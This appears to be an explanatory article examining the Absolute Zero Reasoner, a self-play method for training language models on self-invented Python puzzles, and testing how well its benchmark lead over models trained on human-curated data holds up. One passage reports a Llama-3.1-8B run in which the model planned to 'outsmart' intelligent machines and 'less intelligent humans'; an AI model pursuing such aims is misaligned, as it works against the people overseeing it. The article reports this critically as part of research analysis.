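# Absolute Zero Reasoner's benchmark results against models trained on human-curated data

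## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and what was claimed for it?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for improving a large language model's reasoning without using problems written by people. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions and write computer code. Under AZR, the model invents small puzzles about programs written in Python, tries to solve them, and receives a numerical reward based on the result. The Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks the answers. The models trained this way are also called AZR. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University described the method in a May 2025 preprint, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and presented it later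 that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### The claim and how it spread

The paper became known for its claim that AZR outperformed models trained on human-curated data, meaning problems, answers or tests that people wrote, chose or prepared for training. Its abstract reports the best overall performance on coding and mathematical reasoning, ahead of "existing zero-setting models" that had learned from tens of thousands of such examples. Those models had trained on coding or mathematics problems, the same broad kinds that the tests contain, while AZR had trained only on its own puzzles.

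The claim covers only models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small for a language model. It is based on an average that weights coding and mathematics equally. On that average, the better of the two main AZR models scored 1.8 points higher than the previous best. For mathematics alone, the authors claim only "competitive" results.

The paper drew modest attention at first. Jacobine (2025) linked to it on 12 May from LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, in a post also titled *Absolute Zero*, which received four comments. In the preprint, the model learns "without relying on any external data". In the later abstract on the NeurIPS site, *Absolute Zero*, this became "without relying on any external human or distillation data". Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. The narrower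 phrase is more accurate, but "entirely without external data" still appears a few lines later in the same abstract.

The project received wide coverage in January 2026, when WIRED reported on it. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions* quoted the article at length. WIRED was more cautious than the abstract, writing that AZR "outperformed some models that had received human-curated data". "Some models" leaves room for others that did better, which the abstract's "existing zero-setting models" does not obviously do. The article was bolder about the future, quoting Zilong Zheng, one of the paper's two senior authors, who looked ahead to models that go beyond human teaching and called this "kind of a way to reach superintelligence". That is a hope about later systems, which a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test cannot confirm.

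### Worked solutions and checkable answers

AZR does without some of what other methods use to train a language model. Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to continue it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. What people add after pretraining takes two forms that are easy to confuse.

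One is the worked solution, which is used in supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a question x, a chain of reasoning c\* and a final answer y\*, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reasoning and answer when given that question. Human experts or a stronger model can write the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues argue that expert labour does not scale well, and that the developers of the most capable model have no stronger model to use.

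The other is a problem with a checkable answer, which gives the model much less information. Each example contains only a question x and its answer y\*, so nobody has to write down how to reach the answer. The model writes its own reasoning, an automatic check compares its final answer with y\*, and the model receives a reward when they match. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the parameters to make responses with high rewards more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

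RLVR often follows a round of supervised fine-tuning. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that RLVR could work without that round, when applied directly to a base model. Researchers now call this the zero setting because it uses no worked solutions from people or other AI systems. It still requires problems, and the training sets for the models in AZR's comparison ranged from about 2,000 problems to 484,000. Someone had to collect those problems and make sure that the answers, or the tests used in place of answers, were right.

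AZR also drops the human-written problems and answers. Methods such as TTRL, which Zhao and colleagues cite as concurrent work, dropped the answers but kept questions written by people. Zhao and colleagues want to remove the dependence on human-written questions because good problems are scarce and get harder to produce as models improve. They also argue, more speculatively, that if an AI system ever surpassed human intelligence, it might have little left to learn from problems set by humans.

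The idea of a machine that sets its own exercises is older than language models. The paper traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s explored a pair of agents in which one invented questions for the other to answer. It also likens AZR to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Practice without a teacher is possible in a board game because the rules are fixed and the result is unambiguous. Reasoning in general has neither fixed rules nor unambiguous results, so the paper proposes running computer code to provide them.

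### The training loop

Every AZR puzzle comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. One program in the paper's examples takes a list of whole numbers, replaces each according to a fixed table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays as it is), and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3] it computes 3 + 1 + 0 and returns 4. Hide any one part of such a triplet and the rest becomes a puzzle. The authors name the three resulting task types after forms of inference:

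- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3], and must predict the output, 4.
- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output 4, and must find an input that produces it. The list [4] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], so the computer runs the program on whatever input the model suggests and compares the outputs.
- **Induction.** The model sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short message about the program, and must write a program that behaves in the same way. It sees only half of the pairs. The computer tests its program on the others as well, so a program that merely lists the examples it was shown will fail.

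Only one of the three task types, induction, requires the solver to write a program. The other two ask it to work out, in words, what a program does, and the same model wrote that program a moment earlier. Short news summaries tend to blur this distinction. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, WIRED describes a model that generates "Python coding problems" and then solves them, which suggests ordinary programming exercises.

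That model is both the proposer, which sets the puzzles, and the solver, which answers them. Before training starts, it needs a stock of triplets. The researchers supply one triplet, a function that returns its input unchanged, and the model generates the rest from written instructions. Its parameters stay fixed while it does so.

Each round of training then begins with proposals. For deduction and abduction, the program that manages the training shows the model six earlier triplets, picked at random, and tells it to write something different. The model produces a new program and an input, and the computer runs the one on the other. A proposal has to get through three checks:

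1. The program runs without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of the modules on a list of forbidden ones, among them those for random numbers, dates and certain system functions.
3. A second run gives the same output as the first, since an answer that changes from run to run would be useless as an answer key.

Running the program produces the output that completes the triplet, which is then added to the stock. For induction tasks, the model instead receives a program already in the stock and proposes a set of inputs for it (ten in the paper's printed example) and a message for the solver. The computer then works out the outputs. The message can take any form except the program itself. In one printed example, it describes the whole procedure, which makes the task close to a normal request for code. In another, it does little more than ask the solver to find the rule.

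The model then switches to the role of solver and works on the accepted puzzles, 64 of each of the three types in every round. If too few proposals have passed the checks, older puzzles from the stock fill the gap. The computer marks the answers, both roles receive rewards, and the training algorithm updates the one set of parameters they share. A full run of 500 rounds uses 96,000 puzzles, including repeats. "Zero data" refers to where the training problems come from, not how many there are.

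In a deduction task, an interpreter runs the program to get the correct output, and the model gets no reward for a wrong answer. This check addresses an objection from several Slashdot commenters, who argued that a model that learns from its own output will amplify its own mistakes. One commenter said that such a system should work where it has a valid test for its results and go wrong where it has none. The need for a test is also the method's main restriction. WIRED noted that AZR works for now only on problems that a computer can easily check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Running the program also shows only whether an answer is right, and the proposer's reward is used to judge whether the puzzle was worth solving.

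### The rewards

A puzzle that the solver always gets right has nothing to teach it, and neither does one that it never gets right. The proposer's reward follows from this. For each proposed puzzle the solver makes eight tries, and s is the share of them that succeed. The reward is then

r_propose = 1 − s, if s lies strictly between 0 and 1

r_propose = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

If the solver succeeds in 2 of its 8 tries, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. With 6 successes the proposer would earn 0.25, and with 8 or none it would earn nothing.

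Zhao and colleagues describe this as a rule that favours tasks of moderate difficulty. Taken literally the formula favours the hardest task that anyone solves at all, since a single success in eight tries earns the maximum of 0.875. It is chance that pulls the proposer back towards the middle. Let p be the true probability that the solver gets a given puzzle right, and let the tries be independent. The proposer's average reward is then

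(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

where the second term removes the cases in which all eight tries fail. The expression is largest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. For a very hard puzzle with p = 0.05 it is only about 0.29, because about two times in three no try succeeds and the proposer gets nothing. So the best puzzle to set, on average, is one that the solver gets right roughly one time in four, and the authors' description is fair after all, if "moderate" may mean fairly hard.

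In the general scheme that the paper calls the Absolute Zero paradigm, the proposer's reward should reflect how much the model would improve by training on a task. AZR instead bases the reward on the solver's success rate, which is easier to measure. It assumes, without measuring the improvement, that puzzles at the edge of the solver's ability are the ones that produce it. This assumption has a long history in reinforcement learning.

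The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Formatting penalties then modify the rewards of both roles. The model has to give its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked parts. An acceptable response keeps the reward for its role, a wrong but correctly formatted response gets −0.5, and a response with formatting errors gets −1. For the proposer, a program that crashes or fails another of the checks counts as a formatting error, so training pushes the model from the start to write code that runs.

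Before using these rewards, the training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the same role and task type, then divides the result by the spread (standard deviation) of rewards in that group. There are six such averages, because there are two roles and three task types. A correct answer therefore counts for more in a type of task where correct answers are rare.

The proposer and solver are to some degree opponents, because the proposer does better when the solver does worse. In the paper's experiments, when one earned higher rewards, the other often earned lower ones. The proposer earns zero reward for unsolvable puzzles, which limits how much it can gain from the solver's failures.

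### What "zero data" leaves out

The paper's results table lists 0 in the data column for AZR. That figure covers only the training done after the starting model. The two main AZR models, AZR-Base-7B and AZR-Coder-7B, started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder respectively, which belong to the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Both starting models had already been pretrained on text that people wrote, and the second also on a large amount of additional program code.

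Pretraining is by far the largest omission. The loop needs a model that can already write working Python, follow a page of instructions and solve at least some of its own puzzles, and a model with random parameters could do none of this. Zhao and colleagues remark that the initial model could have started the loop without any example program. They present this as support for the method's independence, which it is, but it also indicates how much the model had already learned in pretraining. The omission does not by itself make the comparison unfair, because the rival models also started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, though not always the same ones.

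People also wrote the prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives in each role. These ask for a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" and tell the model that the result is "meant to be an I.Q. test". The program must keep track of its state through several transformations of the data. The prompts also suggest using trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming, recursion and backtracking, which are standard topics in computer-science courses. The training therefore relies on human ideas of what makes a good problem, even though it includes no human-written problems.

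The prompts may also help to explain the episode that most alarmed Zhao and colleagues. When they applied AZR to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model at one point planned a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and list the lack of any method for safely managing such self-improving systems among the limitations of their work. Their concern is reasonable, but the model had been instructed to devise a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, which is more or less an instruction to outsmart the reader. The paper prints this one example and gives no count of such passages.

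Human judgement about what works also shaped the curriculum indirectly, through the design of the loop. Researchers chose the three task types, the checks and the reward rule partly by trying alternatives. They tested a fourth task type, in which the solver had to predict what error a faulty program would raise, and left it out when it made no noticeable difference to later performance. They tried building new programs out of old ones, but the model often wrapped an existing program without adding anything to it. They also tried extra rewards for complexity and variety, with no significant gain. This is normal engineering, and the makers of the rival models presumably did much the same.

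The single seed program matters least, because it is the simplest function there is and contains nothing that a model could learn from. An experiment in the paper's appendix is a better guide to what human-written material might have added at this stage. The researchers filled the initial stock with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Coding scores were higher early in training but levelled off at about the same point as without the LeetCode programs, and mathematics scores ended up lower than with the model's own programs. The researchers suggest that a model may learn mathematical reasoning better from material it generated itself. They report the result in a few sentences and without figures, so it is only weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the lack of human examples in the initial stock held AZR back.

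AZR starts from a pretrained model, whereas a later project, described in Levine's *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), starts from models with random parameters and uses no natural data at any stage of their training. One model, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a minimal abstract computer that can in principle carry out any computation, and the programs produce sequences of bytes. A second model, the learner, tries to predict those sequences. The generator earns rewards for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict, much as AZR's proposer does for puzzles. Levine then tests the learner on natural data, which it was never trained on, and finds that its predictions improve in a regular way as computation increases. He presents this as an initial proof of concept for pretraining.

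## How were the models tested and scored?

Zhao and colleagues compared AZR with competing models on nine public tests written by others, three in coding and six in mathematics. Each score is the percentage of questions the model got right.

### The coding tests

HumanEval+ has 164 questions. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, usually with examples, and the model has to write the rest. A sample from a talk by EvalPlus (2023), the project behind the test, gives the name `fibonacci(n)`, the instruction to return the nth Fibonacci number, and two examples showing that the tenth is 55 and the first is 1.

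A computer runs each program on a set of inputs, and the program gets credit only if every output is right. The original HumanEval had about 10 of these checks per question, which let some faulty programs through. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more automatically generated checks and caught wrong code that had previously passed. The average is now 784 per question, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).

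MBPP+ extends Mostly Basic Programming Problems in the same way, from 3 checks per task to about 105. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes the original set as 974 short tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. MBPP+ keeps only some of them. EvalPlus cut the set from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the original checks were wrong. It told users to expect scores about 4 points higher as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. AZR-Coder-7B's score of 69.6 matches 263 correct answers out of 378 but no whole number out of 399, so Zhao and colleagues must have used the newer version.

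LiveCodeBench is much harder. Its problems come from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. One of the easy ones, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, describes three cards lettered a, b and c in some order. The program must print "YES" if swapping at most one pair can put them in alphabetical order, and "NO" otherwise. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains that the test's makers keep adding new problems so that testers can use ones a model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

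Zhao and colleagues used versions 1 to 5 of LiveCodeBench together. That release has 880 problems, according to the test's documentation as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. AZR-Coder-7B solved 31.7% of them. Much larger models have since come close to the maximum score. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists a top score of 90.5% in September 2026 on the company's own version of the test, which it no longer runs on new models.

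### The maths tests

For the six maths tests, a program scores only the final answer, which it finds in the model's response and compares with the stored one. A model can therefore get full marks for a lucky guess and none for a sound argument with a slip at the end. The program can also mark a correct answer wrong if it does not treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, therefore recommend checking whether two expressions are equivalent instead of matching their text. Otherwise a model can appear to improve at maths when it has only learned to format its answers the way the program expects.

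AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Each has 30 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. AMC 2023 has 40 questions from the earlier round. MATH500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics. Minerva has undergraduate-level questions, many in physics and other sciences, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many questions Minerva and OlympiadBench contain, but their reported scores are consistent with 272 and 675, respectively.

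### In and out of distribution

Zhao and colleagues call all nine tests out-of-distribution for AZR, meaning that the questions differ in kind from those it trained on. The label clearly fits the mathematics tests, since AZR's training contained no maths problems as such. It fits the coding tests less well, because an induction puzzle can closely resemble a HumanEval+ question. Both give a description and some examples and ask for a function, and the main difference is that a person wrote the HumanEval+ question. The label also refers only to AZR's own training, so the test questions may still have appeared in the text used for pretraining.

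Three further tests are in-distribution, because they use the same kinds of task as AZR's puzzles. CruxEval-I tests abduction (finding an input), while CruxEval-O and LiveCodeBench-Execution test deduction (predicting an output), and none of the three covers induction. The published version of LiveCodeBench-Execution has 479 items. The researchers used these tests to follow the model's progress during training, and the scores don't count towards the averages behind AZR's headline claim. For AZR-Base-7B, all three scores rose steadily, but their curves did not closely match those for general coding and mathematics, so improvement on the puzzles did not guarantee an equal gain on the tests used for the headline claim.

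### From nine scores to one

The overall average is the mean of two other means, one for each subject. For AZR-Coder-7B the calculation is:

code average = (83.5 + 69.6 + 31.7) / 3 = 61.6

maths average = (20.0 + 10.0 + 57.5 + 72.6 + 36.4 + 38.2) / 6 = 39.1

overall average = (61.6 + 39.1) / 2 ≈ 50.4

Each coding test therefore counts for a sixth of the result and each maths test for a twelfth. This weighting is a reasonable way to stop the more numerous maths tests from dominating, but it benefits AZR. A plain mean of the nine scores would give AZR-Coder-7B 46.6 and cut its lead over the next-best model, the maths-trained Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), from 1.8 points to about 0.4.

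Within each subject, every test has the same weight, however few questions it has. The table shows how this affects the value of a single question. The numbers of correct answers were calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Questions | AZR-Coder-7B correct | Score | One question moves the test by | One question moves the overall average by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 137 | 83.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
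| MBPP+ | 378 | 263 | 69.6 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| LiveCodeBench v1-5 | 880 | 279 | 31.7 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6 | 20.0 | 3.33 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3 | 10.0 | 3.33 | 0.28 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 23 | 57.5 | 2.50 | 0.21 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 363 | 72.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Minerva | 272 | 99 | 36.4 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 258 | 38.2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

One AIME question counts as much toward the overall average as nearly three HumanEval+ questions or more than twenty OlympiadBench questions. The two AIME tests and AMC 2023 have 100 of the 2,969 questions but carry a quarter of the weight in the overall average. AZR-Coder-7B got nine AIME questions right across both years. Six or seven more or fewer correct answers would shift its overall average by as much as its lead.

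### One fixed answer per question

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer to the same question every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

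Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for AZR and all its rivals so that others could reproduce the scores. This method produces one fixed answer per problem, which is a crude measure of ability. A model that would solve an AIME problem in six out of ten random attempts gets either full credit or none. Greedy decoding may also suit some models better than others. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 (equivalent to greedy decoding) to 1, accuracy on the maths tests they used changed by as much as 15 points, and the best results tended to come at higher temperatures.

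Greedy decoding also doesn't remove the randomness in training. During AZR's training, the model's answers are sampled randomly, as are the earlier triplets it is shown before proposing a new puzzle. A second run from the same starting model would produce different puzzles and a somewhat different final model, with its own repeatable scores. Zhao and colleagues report one score per model on each test, with no margin of error, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

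### How much small tests vary

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a different source of variation, the randomness in a finished model's answers. They ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. For the two small tests, AIME and AMC, they reported a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 5 to 15 points. Their later, broader table mostly shows 2 to 6 points on these tests, and is the better guide here because it includes some of AZR's rivals.

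Scores also depended on the hardware and software used for testing. One 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 6 points across five computing clusters with different hardware, even when averaged over several random seeds. Changing the testing software left one model's score unchanged and lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7.

Their study appeared a month before AZR, so they could not test it, but they re-tested three of the rivals in AZR's comparison, all trained on mathematics: ORZ, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero. They ran each model ten times on the AIME and AMC tests and three times on the others, and tuned the settings for each model. The averages and spreads below are calculated from their results, assuming the six tests vary independently.

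| Model | Maths average in the AZR comparison | Maths average in the re-test | Standard deviation of the average for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 | 0.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 44.3 | 43.4 | 0.9 |
| ORZ | 41.6 | 43.0 | 1.1 |

ORZ's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3 to 19.7, and Oat-Zero's on AIME 2025 fell from 16.7 to 8.8. The maths averages changed by 1.4 points at most, partly because scores on the three larger tests vary less. Since maths is half of the overall average, randomness in the maths answers would typically shift that average by 0.3 to 0.5 points. That is too little to explain a 1.8-point lead by itself, but the estimate leaves out randomness in the coding tests, which the study did not cover.

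The re-test also omits AceCoder and CodeR1, the coding-trained models compared with AZR. It includes Eurus2 Prime, from the makers of PRIME-Zero, another model in that comparison. But Hochlehnert and colleagues list Eurus2 Prime among models that learned from worked solutions, so it is probably not PRIME-Zero.

A model's score also depends partly on which questions a test happens to contain, and rerunning the same questions doesn't measure this effect. If a test's n questions are a random draw from a large supply of similar ones, and a model gets a proportion p of them right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For AZR-Coder-7B on AIME 2024, this is √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or about 7.3 percentage points. For its overall average across all nine tests, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The uncertainty in a comparison between two models depends on how often the two models get the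 same questions right or wrong, so calculating it would require their results on each question.

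## Did AZR beat models trained on human-written problems?

One of the two main AZR models beat all ten rivals on the overall average. AZR-Coder-7B scored 50.4, while the best rival, ORZ, scored 48.6. The other main model, AZR-Base-7B, scored 46.8 and finished behind four rivals. The table lists the averages that Zhao and colleagues published, from highest overall to lowest. It also includes Alibaba's instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the ten rivals.

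| Model | Starting model | Training problems | Code average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| ORZ | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-2k | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| AceCoder-RM (instruct) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22,000 | 58.3 | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| CodeR1-12k | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
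| AZR-Base-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 million worked examples, 150,000 feedback pairs | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule (instruct) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22,000 | 55.4 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| AceCoder-Rule (coder) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
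| AceCoder-RM (coder) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 57.3 | 27.5 | 42.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The starting models differ, so a gap between two rows may be due as much to them as to the training problems. The results table in the AZR paper lists the coder model as PRIME-Zero's starting point, which looks like a mistake. The paper's appendix lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a variant pretrained further on mathematics. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, by PRIME-Zero's makers Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), and their model card, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero* (2025), also list Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

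### How human were the rivals' problems?

Zhao and colleagues call the competing models' training data human-curated and, in one caption, "expert-labeled". That description is much more accurate for some of the models' data than for others'.

SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero each trained on 8,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. The MATH500 test comes from the same collection, so both models had trained on very similar questions.

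It also fits CodeR1. In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) took 2,000 problems from LeetCode and, for the larger version, added 10,000 from TACO, a collection from programming-contest sites. They began with 26,000 TACO problems and kept only those that passed their checks. Some problems had wrong tests, and others depended on an image that the model could not see. Such flaws can lead to a faulty program being rewarded, and Liu and Zhang found that these false rewards interfered with the model's learning.

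The two largest sets mix human and machine work. For *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (ORZ), Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected AIME questions up to 2023 and several public sets of maths problems, then added program-generated reasoning tasks. They had a language model attempt the problems and dropped those it never solved or solved too often. Zhao and colleagues put the resulting set at 57,000 examples. Hu and colleagues give "tens of thousands" in one passage and about 129,000 in another, so the table may understate ORZ's data.

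For PRIME-Zero, Cui and colleagues kept 457,000 maths problems from a public collection that ranges from Chinese high-school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They added 27,000 programming problems from contest collections. People wrote most of this material, though a language model helped turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

Unlike the other models, AceCoder trained on questions written by an AI model. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, took three existing sets of programming questions and Python functions and gave every entry to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. They asked it to write a new question in the style of LeetCode and to "imagine" about 20 tests for it. Many of the tests were wrong, so the researchers had a larger Qwen model write a program for each question and deleted every test that this program failed. This left about 87,000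 questions, with 16 tests per question. The researchers trained AceCoder on a quarter of these questions, about 22,000, which they chose for their difficulty.

People designed AceCoder's procedure, but a language model wrote the questions and the tests. In two of the four AceCoder versions (marked RM, for reward model), a second neural network, trained to tell better programs from worse ones, scored each program. In the two versions marked Rule, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. AZR's lead over any of the four is weak evidence about human-written problems, because AceCoder hardly used them. It is better evidence that a model's own puzzles can be about as useful for training as problems from a stronger model.

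Hu, Cui, Zeng and their respective colleagues all used a model's success rate to select problems of suitable difficulty. Cui and colleagues did this during training, keeping problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. AZR's proposer reward serves much the same purpose, but AZR has to create suitable problems, whereas the other teams only had to find them in a large stock.

The size of that stock is a poor guide to how much a model trained. Cui and colleagues used 256 problems per training step, and their published curves for PRIME-Zero run for a little over 200 steps, or 50,000 to 60,000 problems. If the released model came from this run, it trained on about an eighth of the 484,000. AceCoder trained on its 22,000 questions once. AZR trained on 96,000 puzzles, including repeats, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models trained for more steps than is typical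 in the zero setting. AZR may therefore have trained more than some rivals, despite the 0 in its row.

Training on more human data did not lead to a higher overall score either. PRIME-Zero used by far the most data and had the lowest overall score. CodeR1 scored slightly higher overall with 2,000 problems than with 12,000 because its maths average was 2.1 points higher. The AZR abstract's phrase "tens of thousands" is accurate for ORZ and AceCoder, but CodeR1-2k, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero each used fewer than ten thousand problems.

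### Coding

AZR-Coder-7B had the highest coding average, 61.6, and CodeR1-12k was second with 61.3. The average combines three scores, so a lead of 0.3 points is 0.9 points in total. That equals about one and a half HumanEval+ questions, which are worth 0.61 points each.

Larger differences on the individual tests lie behind this near-tie. The published percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers:

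| Test | Questions | AZR-Coder-7B | CodeR1-12k |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 137 | 133 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 263 | 278 |
| LiveCodeBench v1-5 | 880 | 279 | 258 |
| All three | 1,422 | 679 | 669 |

AZR-Coder-7B outperformed CodeR1-12k on LiveCodeBench's contest problems but did worse on the short beginner tasks of MBPP+. The LiveCodeBench result is mildly surprising because all of CodeR1's training problems came from contest sites, while AZR-Coder-7B trained on no contest problems.

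Liu and Zhang's own measurements would put CodeR1-12k ahead of AZR-Coder-7B. In their tests, CodeR1-12k scored 83.5 on HumanEval+, 74.3 on MBPP+ and 29.7 on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. The average is 62.5, which is 1.2 points more than Zhao and colleagues found for the same model and 0.9 more than AZR-Coder-7B's score. Inexperience with HumanEval+ is an unlikely explanation, since Liu and Zhang helped to create it. But combining scores from two laboratories can't establish that CodeR1 is better, because AZR-Coder-7B might also have scored higher in Liu and Zhang's set-up. Zhao and colleagues at least tested all the models themselves. However, the 1.2-point difference between the laboratories' scores for CodeR1 is four times AZR's 0.3-point lead in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the two models are level in coding as far as anyone can tell from these numbers.

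A tie is still a good result for AZR-Coder-7B, since CodeR1 was trained on 12,000 carefully checked programming problems. AZR-Base-7B scored 55.2, lower than all six rival models trained on coding and slightly lower than ORZ, which was trained on maths and general reasoning.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, three of the four maths-trained models scored higher than both AZR models. AZR-Coder-7B scored 39.1, which was 6.7 points below PRIME-Zero, 5.2 below Oat-Zero and 2.5 below ORZ. The fourth maths-trained model, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored 38.5, between AZR-Coder-7B and AZR-Base-7B, which scored 38.4. Both AZR models beat all the coding-trained models, the best of which scored 37.4.

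The maths-trained models scored 77.0 to 81.8 on MATH500, against 72.6 for AZR-Coder-7B. Leaving that test out narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order. On the other five tests, AZR-Coder-7B averages 32.4, against 38.8 for PRIME-Zero, 37.1 for Oat-Zero and 33.5 for ORZ. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested Oat-Zero and ORZ, both kept maths averages well above AZR-Coder-7B's 39.1.

The AZR paper describes the model's maths results as "competitive", which is about right for a model whose training contained no maths problems as such. But on these results, a developer who wanted the best 7-billion-parameter model for maths would have done better to train on human-written maths problems.

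### How firm is the overall lead?

The overall claim depends on AZR-Coder-7B's 1.8-point lead over ORZ, which this table breaks down by test. The last column applies the published weights of a sixth for each coding test and a twelfth for each maths test.

| Test | AZR-Coder-7B | ORZ | Difference | Effect on the overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 80.5 | +3.0 | +0.50 |
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 64.3 | +5.3 | +0.88 |
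| LiveCodeBench v1-5 | 31.7 | 22.0 | +9.7 | +1.62 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | +6.7 | +0.56 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 16.7 | −6.7 | −0.56 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5 | 60.0 | −2.5 | −0.21 |
| MATH500 | 72.6 | 81.8 | −9.2 | −0.77 |
| Minerva | 36.4 | 32.7 | +3.7 | +0.31 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.2 | 45.0 | −6.8 | −0.57 |

Most of AZR-Coder-7B's lead over ORZ comes from LiveCodeBench, where it solved about 85 more of the 880 problems, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck. Only six or seven more correct AIME answers would have produced an overall lead of the same size, but AIME contributed nothing because each model got nine questions right across the two years.

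The weighting matters more. A plain average of all nine tests, which gives coding a third of the weight instead of half, almost removes the lead. With the total of the three coding scores first and the total of the six maths scores second, the sums are:

AZR-Coder-7B: (184.8 + 234.7) / 9 = 419.5 / 9 = 46.6

ORZ: (166.8 + 249.5) / 9 = 416.3 / 9 = 46.3

The difference before rounding is 0.36 points. One AIME question is worth 0.37 points in an unweighted average, so one more correct AIME answer from ORZ would have erased the lead.

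There is no uniquely correct weighting. If w is the share of the total that goes to coding, AZR-Coder-7B's lead over ORZ is

6.0w − 2.5(1 − w)

which is positive whenever w is more than about 0.29. The plain average, with w at one third, is only just above that. Counting every question equally gives coding 48% of the weight, and AZR-Coder-7B then leads by 1,431 correct answers to 1,404 out of 2,969. AZR-Coder-7B therefore comes out ahead under the obvious choices, by margins between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics would prefer ORZ.

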